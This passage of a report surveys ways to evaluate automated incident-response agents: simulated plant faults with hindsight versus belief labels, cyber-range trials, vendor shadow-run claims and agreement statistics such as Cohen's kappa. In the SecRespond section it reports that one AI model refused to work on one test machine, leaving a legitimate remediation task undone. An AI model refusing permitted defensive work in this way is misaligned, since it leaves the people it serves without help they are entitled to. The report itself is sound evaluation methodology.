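When people never took the proposed action and there is no useful boundary, a tester without a credible model can calculate only bounds. In the ten-decision example, 90 of the 107 matching incidents ended without serious damage. The defender would have had the same results in those 107 if it had acted at the same times as the analysts. Its results in the other 893 are unknown. Its success rate over all 1,000 incidents therefore lies between 9%, if it failed in all 893, and 98.3%, if it succeeded in all of them. These bounds hold whatever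 the analysts' reasons were, but they are far too wide to help an organisation choose a defender. With one decision per incident and the same 80% agreement, the range would be 20 percentage points wide.

A tester can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how misleading the log is. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) expresses this limit as Λ, the largest factor by which the true probabilities of what happens next may differ from those in the data. Λ = 1 means they are the same. In a sepsis simulator, one estimate of a policy's value was 0.53 at Λ = 1, 0.52 at Λ = 2 and 0.34 at Λ = 4. A tester could report the Λ at which a defender no longer looks better than the analysts. People who know how often the analysts rely on phone calls and business knowledge could then judge whether the log is likely to be that misleading.

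## Plant faults with every action tried: labels that know the cause and labels that do not

A log of real incidents records the result of only one action in each situation, but a simulator can return to the same moment and try the others. *Gather or Act?* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026) does this with a simulated chemical plant. Its dataset, TE-GvA, gives the cost of every possible action at 9,908 decision points, each with 4 to 35 actions. The incidents are equipment faults and process disturbances, not attacks, but the defender must choose, as security teams do, whether to investigate first or act at once on the most likely cause.

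Suppose the readings from one group of sensors stop changing. The network link that carries them may have failed, so the controller keeps using the last values it received. Or the input/output (I/O) module that digitizes the sensors' signals may have frozen, so it keeps sending the same values. The controller uses the same numbers in both cases, so the plant behaves identically. Repairing the link takes about 40 minutes, and replacing the module takes about an hour. After the wrong repair, the controller still uses old readings while the plant drifts towards a protective shutdown. Tracing the link takes two minutes and identifies the right cause 97% of the time.

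The defender can't investigate indefinitely, because evidence in the simulation expires. An alert is valid for ten minutes unless the system repeats it, and a trace result is valid for 15. In a cyber attack, a hasty response can also destroy evidence. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), on how police officers respond to cyber incidents, warns that switching off a computer can erase decryption keys from its memory, but also that hesitation can permanently lose evidence.

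### Running the same moment again and again

The plant is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation that Eastman Chemical released in the early 1990s. *The Tennessee Eastman process (TEP)* (2026) calls it one of the most widely used benchmarks for process control and fault diagnosis. Its five units are a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a product stripper (Chen, *Tennessee Eastman simulation dataset*). Mohammadi Ruzbahani added a control network, monitoring and 11 tools that the defender can use.

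At each decision point, the program saves the complete state of the simulation. It carries out one action, follows a fixed playbook for the next three hours, and adds up the penalty points. A shutdown adds 100 points, a repair 2 and a trace 0.2. Lost production and running close to the plant's limits add more. The program then restores the saved state and tries the next action. It runs each action four times because the plant, the network and the tools behave partly at random.

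This randomness could make one action look better than another just because its runs had fewer disturbances. To limit the effect, the first run of every action uses the same random numbers, the second run of every action uses another shared set, and so on. This method, called common random numbers, reduced the variance of the differences between actions to 14% of what separate random numbers would have given in one part of the dataset, and to 22% in the other.

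Those two parts are a natural set and a stress set, each based on 1,000 simulated incidents. In the natural set, every sensor link has a backup channel that the defender can switch to within a minute. The stress set has more incidents in which the right repair depends on the evidence, and about half of its incidents have no backup channel. The natural set is natural only relative to the stress set, because Mohammadi Ruzbahani chose the fault rates instead of taking them from a real plant.

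### Two ways to label an action

A label is the cost that the dataset assigns to an action at a decision point. A hindsight label is the action's average cost when every run has the fault that actually occurred. If *c*\* is the true cause, *R* is the number of runs and *J*ₖ(*a* | *c*\*) is the cost of action *a* in run *k*, the hindsight label is

*J*ʰ(*a*) = [*J*₁(*a* | *c*\*) + … + *J*ᵣ(*a* | *c*\*)] / *R*

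with the last term being run *R*. The defender doesn't know the true cause, and a second cause *c*′ may fit the evidence too. A belief label averages the action's cost under both causes, weighted by how probable each one is given everything the defender has observed:

*J*ᵇ(*a*) = π(*c*\*) × *J*ʰ(*a*) + π(*c*′) × *J*′(*a*)

Here *J*′(*a*) is the action's average cost under *c*′, and the two probabilities π(*c*\*) and π(*c*′) add up to 1.

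To calculate *J*′(*a*), the program runs a twin of the incident with the other fault but the same random numbers. It repeats the defender's earlier actions in the twin at the same times, so the defender's history is the same in both. A frozen module affects the controller one step later than a failed link does, so the module fault must start 1.8 seconds earlier for the readings to be identical. In one example, 26% of the summaries of the readings differed without that shift. Including the twins, the dataset required 926,764 simulated runs.

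### When the best action changes

This illustrative example uses the dataset's costs and typical repair times but leaves out the charges for lost production and for running near the limits. Suppose an incident in the stress set has no backup channel, and the plant will shut down in 80 minutes unless the defender fixes the fault. The defender has time for a trace and either repair, but not for both repairs.

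The defender loses 2 points for the right repair and 102 for the wrong one, because the plant shuts down before it can finish the right one. If it runs a trace first and makes the repair the trace indicates, it loses 2.2 points when the trace is right and 102.2 when the trace is wrong, an average of 5.2. In the stress set, the probability of a link failure is 0.388 before any evidence favours either cause, so the belief label for repairing the link is 0.388 × 2 + 0.612 × 102, or 63.2.

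| First action | Cost if the link failed | Cost if the module froze | Belief label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the link | 2 | 102 | 63.2 |
| Replace the module | 102 | 2 | 40.8 |
| Trace the link | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

If the link has failed, the hindsight labels are the costs in the second column, and the best action is to repair the link. Under the belief labels, the best action is to trace it.

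Regret is the loss from the defender's chosen action minus the lowest loss from any available action. With hindsight labels, repairing the failed link at once has a regret of 0, and tracing it first has a regret of 3.2. With belief labels, repairing at once has a regret of 58, and tracing first has a regret of 0. The defender that repaired at once was lucky, because in 61 of 100 cases with the same evidence it would have fixed the wrong part and the plant would have shut down.

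Under belief labels, investigating is not always the best action. In this example, the trace is worth running only while the more likely cause has a probability below about 97%. The simulated monitoring reports a failed link in 5% of 36-second periods and wrongly reports a working link as failed in 0.03%. One such report multiplies the odds of a link failure by about 167, which raises the probability from 0.388 to 0.99. Repairing the link then has a belief label of 2.9 and is the best action again.

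A closer deadline can also make it better to act at once. If the plant will shut down in 61 minutes, a defender that spends two minutes on a trace no longer has time to replace the module. The average cost of tracing first rises to 64.6, so replacing the module immediately, at 40.8, is the best choice even though this will often be the wrong fix.

### How often investigation was the best choice

Under hindsight labels, gathering evidence was the best choice in only 1.1% of all decisions in the natural set and 1.3% in the stress set. Belief labels cover only the incidents where either a sensor link or the matching I/O module is at fault. Mohammadi Ruzbahani calls the decisions in these incidents ambiguous. They make up 42% of the natural set and 58% of the stress set, and for them the two kinds of label give very different answers:

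| Ambiguous decisions | Gathering best, hindsight labels | Gathering best, belief labels |
|---|---|---|
| Natural set | 1.6% | 15.5% |
| Stress set, with backup channel | 1.7% | 12.5% |
| Stress set, no backup channel | 1.8% | 33.1% |

These percentages hardly depend on the penalty for a shutdown. When Mohammadi Ruzbahani varied it between 25 and 400 points, the natural set's percentage, originally 15.5%, stayed between 14.8% and 15.9%. The labels for single decisions are less certain. With only four runs per action, the best action was not statistically distinguishable from the second best in about a third of decisions.

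A backup channel makes investigation less valuable because switching to it disrupts little, is easy to reverse and helps if the link has failed. If the module is at fault, the readings stay frozen after the switch, which reveals the cause. A security team has a similar option when it can isolate a laptop for a few minutes with little disruption. Investigating first is more valuable when the response would stop a payroll server or, as at the HSE, disconnect a national network.

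When gathering evidence was the best choice, the best way to do it was almost always to trace the link. Asking a human operator was never best, even though the operator names the true cause 85% of the time. This is because the playbook that takes over after the first action ignores the operator's answer, so the defender is penalized for asking and gains nothing. The result isn't evidence against consulting people. A replay can undervalue investigation in the same way if the defender searches for data that the stored logs don't contain.

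### Training on each kind of label

Mohammadi Ruzbahani also tested whether belief labels produce a better defender. The main test used gradient-boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. The model predicts each action's cost from the evidence that is still valid, then chooses the action with the lowest. One version learned from hindsight labels and the other from belief labels. Mohammadi Ruzbahani chose the comparisons in advance and used the test incidents only once.

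On the stress set, training on belief labels reduced average regret from 2.20 to 1.95 points, or 11%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 0.04 to 0.51 points. In ambiguous decisions without a backup channel, regret fell by 27%. On the natural set, regret fell from 1.08 to 1.06, which is not a significant difference.

Those scores use belief labels, which might favour the model trained on them. Scoring with hindsight labels gives almost the same reduction on the stress set, 0.24 points, but the confidence interval just includes zero. The 27% reduction becomes 21% and is still significant. The benefit therefore seems real where the evidence is ambiguous and there is no backup, but such cases are far more common in the stress set than in the natural set. In the natural test set, the choice affected the probability of a shutdown in only 116 of 784 decisions, so the test could have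 missed a small benefit.

A model trained on hindsight labels does well because those labels match the belief labels on average. In the worked example, the hindsight label for repairing the link is 2 points in 38.8% of cases and 102 in the others, which averages to the belief label of 63.2. A model that predicts these point values will learn the average if it sees enough similar cases. But the individual hindsight labels vary around it with a standard deviation of 49 points. Belief labels remove this variation, so the model can learn the same average from fewer cases.

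A model that copies the best action instead of predicting costs has a worse problem. With hindsight labels, the best action is to repair the link in 38.8% of the cases and to replace the module in the rest. Tracing the link is never the best action, so more data wouldn't help. Researchers call this the imitation gap. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) explains that an expert who has information the learner lacks never demonstrates how to explore.

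*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives a simple example. The learner starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and can see only the squares nearby. The teacher knows where the goal is and always walks straight to it. From the middle, a learner that imitates the teacher goes left or right with equal probability at each step, when it should walk to one end to check for the goal. A defender could acquire the same fault from response plans that experts wrote after an attack, when they already knew what had happened.

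One remedy is to let the learner explore for itself. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) has the learner act with limited information, then trains it to predict what the informed expert would do next, given everything the learner has tried so far. The expert still never explores, but the learner can use its failed searches as evidence about where the answer is.

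A model trained on labels that used only the cause favoured by the evidence had 0.59 points more regret on the stress set than one trained on hindsight labels. Moderate errors in the probabilities did no measurable harm. When Mohammadi Ruzbahani halved or doubled the weight of the evidence and shifted the initial odds by a factor of about 2.7, the resulting models were never significantly worse than the one trained on hindsight labels.

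Fixed playbooks did much worse on the stress set. One that acted first had an average regret of 6.35 and one that investigated first had 3.40, compared with 1.95 for the best model. The act-first playbook still chose correctly between investigating and acting in 86% of decisions, because acting was usually right, but its few mistakes led to very high regret. This is another reason to be careful with agreement rates, since a defender can match the reference answer in most cases and still fail in those where mistakes do the most harm.

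The best model too often made the opposite mistake, gathering evidence when it should have acted at once. It did this in 47% of the 75 stress-set decisions where acting at once was at least 10 points better.

### Grading a replay without knowing the ending

The final forensic report on an attack gives a replay's scorer the same advantage as a hindsight label would. In the laptop example, a defender that isolated the laptop as soon as EDR reported the script would have a lead time of 97 minutes. One that first spent ten minutes checking the script would have only 87, and the check would appear to have slowed it down for no benefit.

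But suppose only one in ten such alerts is an attack, and the check always gives the right answer. Suppose also that a defender loses 1 point for each minute of delay and 20 for a wrongful containment. Isolating every laptop immediately would lose an average of 18 points per alert, while checking first would lose 1. Immediate isolation is better only if more than two-thirds of such alerts are attacks. A tester could find this out without belief labels by averaging the points lost over many replayed alerts, provided that harmless ones appear in realistic proportions.

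People find it hard to ignore an outcome even when they think they should. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, asked 692 people to judge a physician's decision to operate on a heart patient despite an 8% risk of death. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision 1.81 on average if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. Even those who said that outcomes shouldn't count gave higher ratings after a success.

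An experiment with medical supervisors is closer to the problem of skipped investigation. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, gave 62 supervisors descriptions of trainee doctors who treated one likely illness without considering or testing for another. The same omission received an average mark of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient happened to recover and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The study took place in the Netherlands, where the pass mark is 6, so only the first average was a pass.

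Scoring rules can add to the problem. The rubric in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the top mark for speed to an agent that contains a threat as soon as it identifies it, and the lowest mark for long, risky delays. That is reasonable if the evidence was already convincing, but one of the rubric's examples of good timing is an agent that notices suspicious traffic and blocks the network connection before inspecting further. A grader who knows the traffic was malicious will probably think the threat was obvious earlier than it was. The rubric also marks agents down for unnecessary damage, but this reduces the incentive to act rashly only if the test includes harmless traffic.

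Graders should therefore judge each proposal before they learn how the incident ended. They would see only the evidence available when the proposal was made, list the explanations that fit it, and estimate how probable each explanation is and how much harm each action would do if that explanation were true. They can take starting probabilities from the organisation's records of similar alerts. These estimates will be rougher than those in a simulation, but the results from the plant suggest that rough probabilities are more useful than committing to the most likely explanation.

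### If an attacker controls the evidence

Mohammadi Ruzbahani limits the claims to faults because the method depends on knowing how often each kind of evidence is wrong. An attacker can forge reports and change behaviour when the defender responds, which a broken link can't do. In the worked example, a single report of a failed link raised the probability of that fault to 99%. An attacker who faked that report would make the defender repair a working link while the plant drifted towards shutdown.

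An attacker could also freeze the readings and produce the same symptoms. A defender that considers only a failed link and a frozen module would then have no correct explanation to choose. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026) does model an attack on an industrial system. Its defender can't observe the attacker's progress, so it keeps a probability for each possible state of the system and updates these probabilities from network measurements. Their accuracy depends on how well the model describes what the attacker does and what traces each step leaves.

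TE-GvA's belief labels also cover only one pair of causes. Every other decision has a hindsight label, even when the defender can't tell whether an incident has begun, which is the most important uncertainty for wrongful containment.

Since a fixed playbook takes over after the first action, the dataset can't evaluate a defender's full sequence of decisions. The simulated runs also end after three hours, so an action that only postpones a shutdown beyond that point scores as well as one that prevents it.

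## Defenders allowed to act in test networks

A simulator calculates only the effects that its designer thought to include. On an isolated network of working machines, a tester can let the defender act and see whether each command works, what else it disrupts and what the attacker does next. For example, if the defender tried to isolate laptop A, the tester would see if the command failed or if the attacker moved to laptop B.

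### A two-hour attack on 37 machines

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, published in September 2026 by a team mainly from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, tested four automated defenders in a network of 37 virtual machines. The network imitated an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and pays salaries. In some episodes, simulated employees sent e-mails, opened files and used internal websites.

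The attacker was Lore, a program that chooses its own attack steps. In its "Guided" setting it took the fastest route to the payroll server, and in its "Exploratory" setting it spread more widely. Each episode started from the same snapshot and lasted two hours, about as long as Lore needed to reach its goals when nobody intervened.

The security monitoring system Wazuh supplied the alerts and carried out the defenders' commands. Every 30 seconds, a defender could switch off a machine, block its traffic to other parts of the network, or wait. The four defenders were:

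- a baseline that did nothing
- a simple rule that acted against any machine named in an alert
- a policy that learned by trial and error in a simulator where every alert was correct
- a noise-trained policy that learned the same way, but with 1% false alerts and 1% missed ones.

Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At every step, the penalty for a compromised machine was the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings. The penalty for a machine that the defender had switched off was its availability rating, and the penalty for a blocked machine was half that rating. For the payroll server, these penalties were 7, 5 and 2.5 points. Blocking three harmless machines with the same availability rating therefore carried a larger penalty, 7.5 points, than leaving the payroll server compromised.

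The researchers ran 134 episodes, about 30 per defender. The average total costs, where lower is better, were:

| Defender | Guided, no users | Guided, users | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Learned policy | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| Noise-trained policy | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
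| Human operators | not tested | 2,956 | not tested | 2,875 |

Of the two learned policies, only the noise-trained one was more efficient overall than the simple rule, although the paper's abstract makes that claim for both. The other learned policy did worse than the rule in all four conditions, and both did worse than doing nothing.

The noise-trained policy beat doing nothing only against the Exploratory attacker, and that result is uncertain. If the researchers divided the episodes evenly, each average comes from about eight episodes. The policy's scores varied so much between episodes that its 2,278-point lead with users present has a margin of error of about 4,000 points.

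Five people with experience in log analysis did the same task, three against Guided and two against Exploratory. The two who faced Exploratory allowed 1,806 points of attack damage and caused 1,069 points of disruption, compared with 3,032 and 5,565 for the noise-trained policy. The three who faced Guided did no better than the baseline that did nothing, so the scoring left little to gain from acting against it.

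That result depends heavily on the penalty for a compromised machine. Against Guided, the noise-trained policy would match doing nothing if the penalty were 25% higher in episodes without users, or 3.4 times as high in episodes with them. The paper gives a single figure of roughly 30%, which fits only the episodes without users.

The simulated users made the task harder because their ordinary work set off false alerts. Against Guided, they doubled the simple rule's total penalty. Most of the increase came from disruption, but the penalty for the attack itself also rose, from 931 to 1,479 points. The researchers suggest that Lore gained time while the defender dealt with false alerts, so a wrongful containment may also delay a correct one. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) argues that simulated users are essential in training too, because without them a defender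 may learn to stop attacks by disrupting normal traffic.

### The same kinds of defender in simulation

*The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) scored the same four types of defender in the simulator used for training. With perfect alerts, the defender that did nothing lost about 81,000 points, while the simple rule lost 6,147 and the learned policy 6,501. With 1% false and missed alerts, the defender that did nothing still lost about 81,000, but the three active defenders lost between 60,355 and 62,453.

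The simulated episodes ran for longer, so these totals can't be compared with those from the test range, but the rankings can. With noisy alerts, the three active defenders ranked in the same order in the simulation as on the range: noise-trained policy, simple rule, learned policy. But doing nothing came last by a wide margin in the simulation, whereas on the range it beat two of the three active defenders in every condition. An organisation that relied on the simulation would have concluded that any of these defenders was better than none.

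One likely reason is that the simulated attackers searched the whole network, while Guided ignored machines away from its route. In the simulator, a defender could also shut the attacker out completely. On the range, Lore started from a machine without Wazuh's software, so the defenders could neither see that machine nor switch it off. Nobody noticed this oversight until the tests were over.

The simulator also underestimated false alerts. On the range, each observable attack step had a 3.3% chance of a false alert at any moment when users were present, and 1.7% when they weren't. False alerts on the range were concentrated on certain machines and attack steps, but the simulator spread them evenly. Nyberg and colleagues did not test how accurately the simulator predicts what happens on the range.

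### When commands fail or break something

According to an appendix on what went wrong in the range, commands sometimes failed because Wazuh's queue was full, but the scoring counted every command as successful as soon as the defender sent it. The defender was then penalized for switching off a machine that was still running, possibly with the attacker still on it. A tester could avoid this by checking the machine's state after each command.

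Other commands worked but had side effects. An early version of the blocking command also cut the machine's link to Wazuh, so the defender received no further alerts from a machine that might still be compromised. The researchers dropped a command for deleting user accounts because Lore usually took over the main administrator account, and deleting that account broke the machine. A replay would probably score all these proposals as correct containment.

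The simulated employees also caused trouble by repeatedly restarting machines that the defender had shut down. The researchers removed their ability to switch machines on, which made the test easier to run but less realistic, since real employees can do this. A real defender would have to tell people why their computers were off.

In some early episodes, the attacker, Lore, was faulty and did very little. The researchers credited the defenders with stopping it until they compared the results with the do-nothing baseline. After that, they started each day by running Lore against an undefended network to confirm that it still worked.

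### Separating a defender's effects from Microsoft's

Results are harder to interpret when another program is defending the same network. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, tested language models alongside Microsoft Defender, which acts on its own to contain accounts. Both researchers work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero, the automated attacker in their test.

NodeZero attacked a laboratory network of eight machines for one to two hours. A language model then read the results and chose which of Microsoft Defender's optional blocking rules to switch on, and NodeZero attacked again. The models changed settings only between attacks. All the containment came from Microsoft's automation, which Prinos and Brush left at its default setting.

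They compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Foundation-Sec-8B, a small security model from Cisco, in four pairs of trials. Each pair shared a first attack with no rules switched on. Adding up the later attacks gives these totals:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Foundation-Sec-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 8 | 8 |
| Blocks by rules the model chose | 30 | 21 |
| Blocks by Microsoft's automation | 1,594 | 3,113 |
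| All blocks | 1,624 | 3,134 |

The rules used by Cisco's model made fewer blocks than Claude's. Counting all blocks makes Cisco's model seem to have protected the network almost twice as well as Claude, but Microsoft's automation made about 99% of the blocks in the Cisco model's trials. In one trial, Cisco's model left every blocking rule off, and the automation still made 926 blocks.

The rules' counts are also unreliable. Microsoft's log records each rule at most once an hour for each process, under the time of the first event, so some blocks are missing. Some recorded blocks had nothing to do with the attack, including most of those by the rule against stealing passwords from memory. Prinos and Brush attribute 69% of that rule's blocks to one ordinary Windows process in one passage and 89% in another, but by either figure most of them didn't stop NodeZero.

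Microsoft's automation also changed its behaviour during the nine days of testing. It made 111 blocks in the first attack on 18 May and 991 in an attack on 20 May, although nobody had changed the settings. Such changes happened partly because alerts left over from earlier attacks raised the machines' risk scores, which led Microsoft Defender to interrupt later attacks almost at once. Resetting the machines didn't clear the alerts or scores, because they were stored in Microsoft's cloud.

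After the second pair of trials, Prinos and Brush began clearing this stored information between runs. The number of blocks in the first attacks of the last two pairs fell to 2 and 71, but large differences remained. In the last pair, the final attack had 34 blocks under Claude and 924 under Cisco's model, even though Claude had switched on three rules and Cisco's model had switched on none.

A tester could turn off Microsoft's automation to measure the model alone, but few customers would run their networks that way. Prinos and Brush recommend reporting the contributions of the model and the automation side by side, and running extra tests that isolate each one. Those tests should include repeated attacks with only the automation active, randomly interspersed with the other tests. Otherwise, a change in Microsoft's product could look like an improvement in the model.

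### Automatic actions in stored logs

The same problem affects historical replays. If an organisation's security product could act by itself during an incident, it may have carried out part of the documented response. At Ireland's Department of Health in 2021, for instance, people decided to install EDR, which then blocked the ransomware.

In the laptop example, the defender proposed disabling the employee's account at 10:16, 54 minutes before an analyst did. Suppose the organisation's EDR had automatically contained the account at 10:24. A tester who mistook this for the analyst's action would calculate a lead of only 8 minutes.

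Both numbers can be useful. The 54 minutes compare the defender with the analyst, while the 8 minutes show how much sooner the organisation would have contained the account if it had added the defender to its existing software. The tester should report them separately and never average the two kinds of case together.

The automatic action also changes the rest of the log. After 10:24, the attacker could no longer use the account, so a slower defender might have no further reason to disable it. The replay would record a missed containment, even though the existing product had already made containment unnecessary. If the organisation later replaced that product, the defender would face attacks that continued past the point where the product would have stopped them.

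A tester needs to know whether software or an analyst started each action. Microsoft Defender logs its automatic account containment under distinct event names, but a ticket may record only that the account was contained. In that case, the tester should mark the action "origin unknown" instead of assuming that an analyst took it. The tester also needs to know which version and settings the product had at the time, since the same software might respond differently today.

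### SecRespond: planning the clean-up

After containment, the compromised machine still has to be repaired. SecRespond, published by Wang and colleagues in July 2026, tests this stage. The agent receives the disk copy and the alerts, along with a scan for software vulnerabilities and a check of the machine's settings. It must report on the scan and the settings check, and plan the repair.

The alerts covered only part of each attack. About 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions could trigger one, and the agent had to find traces of the rest on the disk. On one machine, the attacker broke in through a database that had no password and then ran cryptocurrency-mining software. The attacker also left a login key, a scheduled task and other ways to return, but the only two alerts were for the attacker's remote connection.

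Each of the 280 checkpoints is worth up to 3 points for detection (finding the problem, giving enough evidence and identifying the cause) and 2 for planning a correct and complete repair. An agent that found the login key and cited the file but blamed a stolen password would get 2 detection points. If it proposed deleting the key but left the database open, it would get 1 planning point.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest averages, 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning. None of the 23 models got full marks on any machine. Opus 4.7 refused to work on one of the ten machines, and Wang and colleagues left that machine out of its averages. If the refusal counts as zero, its averages fall to 71.1% and 59.2%, and it loses first place on both. An organisation facing that attack would have received no help from Opus 4.7, just as Hugging Face received none from the commercial models it first tried.

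Some planning scores were low because the models lacked a routine to follow. Wang and colleagues gave the models written procedures that drew on a security team's experience but contained no answers for the test machines. With these procedures, GPT-5.4's planning score on one machine rose from 26% to 83%. But the procedures could also narrow a model's search, and GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 11 or 12 percentage points on two machines.

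The scoring by three language models appears sound, since a security expert who graded a sample without seeing the models' scores gave marks that had a correlation of 0.96 with them. But the expert and the models judged only the written plans, so a plan to delete a compromised administrator account could score well even if it would break the machine, as on the Swedish range.

### Test networks compared with log replay

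The tests differ in what they make realistic and what they cost:

| | Log replay | Swedish test range | Lab with Microsoft Defender | SecRespond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Real | Staged | Staged | Staged |
| Ordinary activity | Real, if someone kept the records | Simulated users | System processes only | Traces on the disk |
| Repeatability | Same evidence each time | Same start, different attacks | Start and attacks both vary | Same disk each time |
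| Main cost | Preparing the evidence | Two and a half hours per episode | Up to four hours per experiment, plus licences | Building the machines and grading the answers |
| Attacker's reaction | None to the defender's proposals | Tries other steps | Tries other steps | None |

Running 134 episodes back to back on the Swedish range, each with half an hour for the network to settle, would take about two weeks. Training each learned policy took 2 million steps, or about two hours in the simulator. At 30 seconds a step, the same training on the range would take almost two years.

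A result from a test network of working machines may not apply elsewhere. *ARENA* (2026) warns that a defender trained on one log format may miss the same attack in another. It proposes changing one part of the test at a time to find out whether a failure comes from the log format, losing track of which machine or account a record refers to, running out of searches, or misreading a policy. Replaying an organisation's own logs avoids much of this problem because the defender reads the same formats it would read in service.

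The main advantage of the test networks is that the attacker can respond to the defender. Unlike the fixed scripts behind SIR-Bench's re-enacted incidents, Lore and NodeZero choose among the steps still available, so they can try another route when one is blocked. But neither study describes an attacker that learns patterns in a defender's behavior and exploits them.

Nyberg and colleagues trained an attacker in the simulator. It moved faster than the attackers the defenders had trained against and probably tended to take a route that raised fewer alerts. Every defender scored significantly worse against it. This attacker was not trained against the defenders, so one that was might do even more damage.

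None of these studies ran the same defender on both stored logs and a live network and compared the scores. The Swedish team has published much of what this comparison needs, including Wazuh's events, Lore's activity log and software that can run on saved data without its actions having any effect. A tester could give each policy the logs from the do-nothing episodes, estimate its cost from the actions it proposes, and compare that estimate with its cost on the range. The tester would have to assume that every command works and that a blocked attacker goes no further, so the estimate would probably understate the cost of the attack.

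## Security agents run beside analysts before they may act

A test network shows how a defender handles staged attacks. Organisations also need to know how it will handle their own alerts, which a live shadow run can show. Almost all published figures on such runs come from companies that sell the agents, and few include enough detail for readers to check them.

### Blackpoint's account-containment agent

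Blackpoint Cyber sells security monitoring to managed service providers, which run computer systems for other companies. In July 2026 it released an agent that locks down stolen Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking* explains that the agent acts only when its confidence passes a threshold. It then suspends the account, forces a password reset and ends open sessions. Less certain cases go to an analyst. In its press release, Blackpoint Cyber (2026) claims that the agent contains a stolen account in under two minutes on average, and in 21 seconds at best.

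Before release, Blackpoint Cyber's agent ran beside the company's analysts until its recommendations consistently matched their judgement. Blackpoint's *AI SOC That Acts in Seconds* adds that the agent had to reach "documented alignment" on each class of threat before it could act on that class. Testing each class separately is sensible because it keeps good results on common alerts from hiding bad results on rarer ones. But Blackpoint doesn't report the length of the run, the number of cases, the agreement rate, the number of wrongful containments, or whether the analysts could see the agent's recommendations.

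Blackpoint trained the agent on its own analysts' past decisions, so some of the agreement may come from copying their habits, including their mistakes. The agent also keeps retraining on new decisions, so customers no longer use the exact version that passed the test. Blackpoint says it continues to validate the agent, but it publishes no results.

The company probably has enough data to estimate an error rate precisely. It says it disrupted a compromised cloud account every 18 minutes on average in 2025, or about 2,400 every 30 days. Few single organisations would see that many even over several years.

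### Rapid7's 99.93%

Rapid7, another security company, uses an agent to investigate alerts in its own SOC. Its *Human Framework, Machine Speed* (2025) claims "99.93% benign disposition accuracy" and a saving of more than 200 analyst hours a week. The company doesn't define this accuracy or say how many alerts it covers, over what period, or how anyone established the right answers. It also gives no figure for missed attacks.

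The published figure most likely means that 99.93% of the alerts the agent called benign were benign, so about 7 in every 10,000 of them would be attacks. It doesn't show what share of all attacks the agent missed, because that depends on how common attacks were. If 500 of every 10,000 alerts were attacks, the agent would have missed about 7 of the 500, or just over 1%. But if only 7 were attacks, a program that called every alert benign would have the same accuracy and miss every attack.

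Microsoft has published more detail about its Dynamic Threat Detection Agent. The website Security Point Break (2026) reports that 626 of the agent's alerts about activity after a break-in were correct and 147 were false, a precision of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 78.1% to 83.6%). This is much lower than Rapid7's figure, but readers can check it. Customers saw these alerts, so this wasn't a shadow run.

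### The 90% rule

UnderDefense, which sells an AI agent for SOCs, publishes two guides that specify when to let an agent act. *The Complete AI SOC Implementation Guide* (2026) requires more than 90% agreement with human decisions over 30 to 60 days, while *AI SOC Analyst* (2026) sets a four-week shadow phase with 90% agreement. Neither guide gives evidence for these numbers. The first places the shadow run at level 2 of a five-level scale and automatic containment at level 3, yet it advertises UnderDefense's own product as handling "Level 2-3 automation from Day 1".

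An agent can pass this test without finding a single attack. If analysts judge 950 of 1,000 alerts to be benign, an agent that always answers "benign" agrees with them 95% of the time. This mix is realistic, since UnderDefense says its system closes more than 95% of investigations as false positives.

An overall agreement rate can also hide poor accuracy on complex cases. UnderDefense puts the accuracy of AI agents on these cases "near 30%", though it doesn't name the data behind that figure. If 5% of alerts were complex, an agent that got 30% of those and all of the others right would still agree with a perfect analyst 96.5% of the time.

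### Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures how much better two judges agree than they would by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. To find *p*ₑ, the agreement expected by chance, the tester assumes that each judge gives each answer at their usual rate but without looking at the alerts. The analysts answer "benign" 95% of the time and the constant agent always does, so both would answer "benign" in 95% of cases. They would never both answer "attack", so *p*ₑ is 0.95. The observed agreement is also 95%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95), or 0.

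The table adds two invented agents, tested on the same 1,000 alerts:

| Agent | Attacks recognised | Benign alerts called attacks | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "benign" | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95.0% | 0 |
| Eager | 40 of 50 | 40 of 950 | 95.0% | 0.59 |
| Cautious | 22 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 97.2% | 0.60 |

The eager and constant agents agree with the analysts equally often, but their kappa scores differ. The eager and cautious agents have nearly the same kappa. If each agent contained a target whenever it reported an attack, the eager agent would make 40 wrongful containments, while the cautious agent would make none but miss 28 attacks. Kappa gives both kinds of error the same weight, so the tester should also publish the counts.

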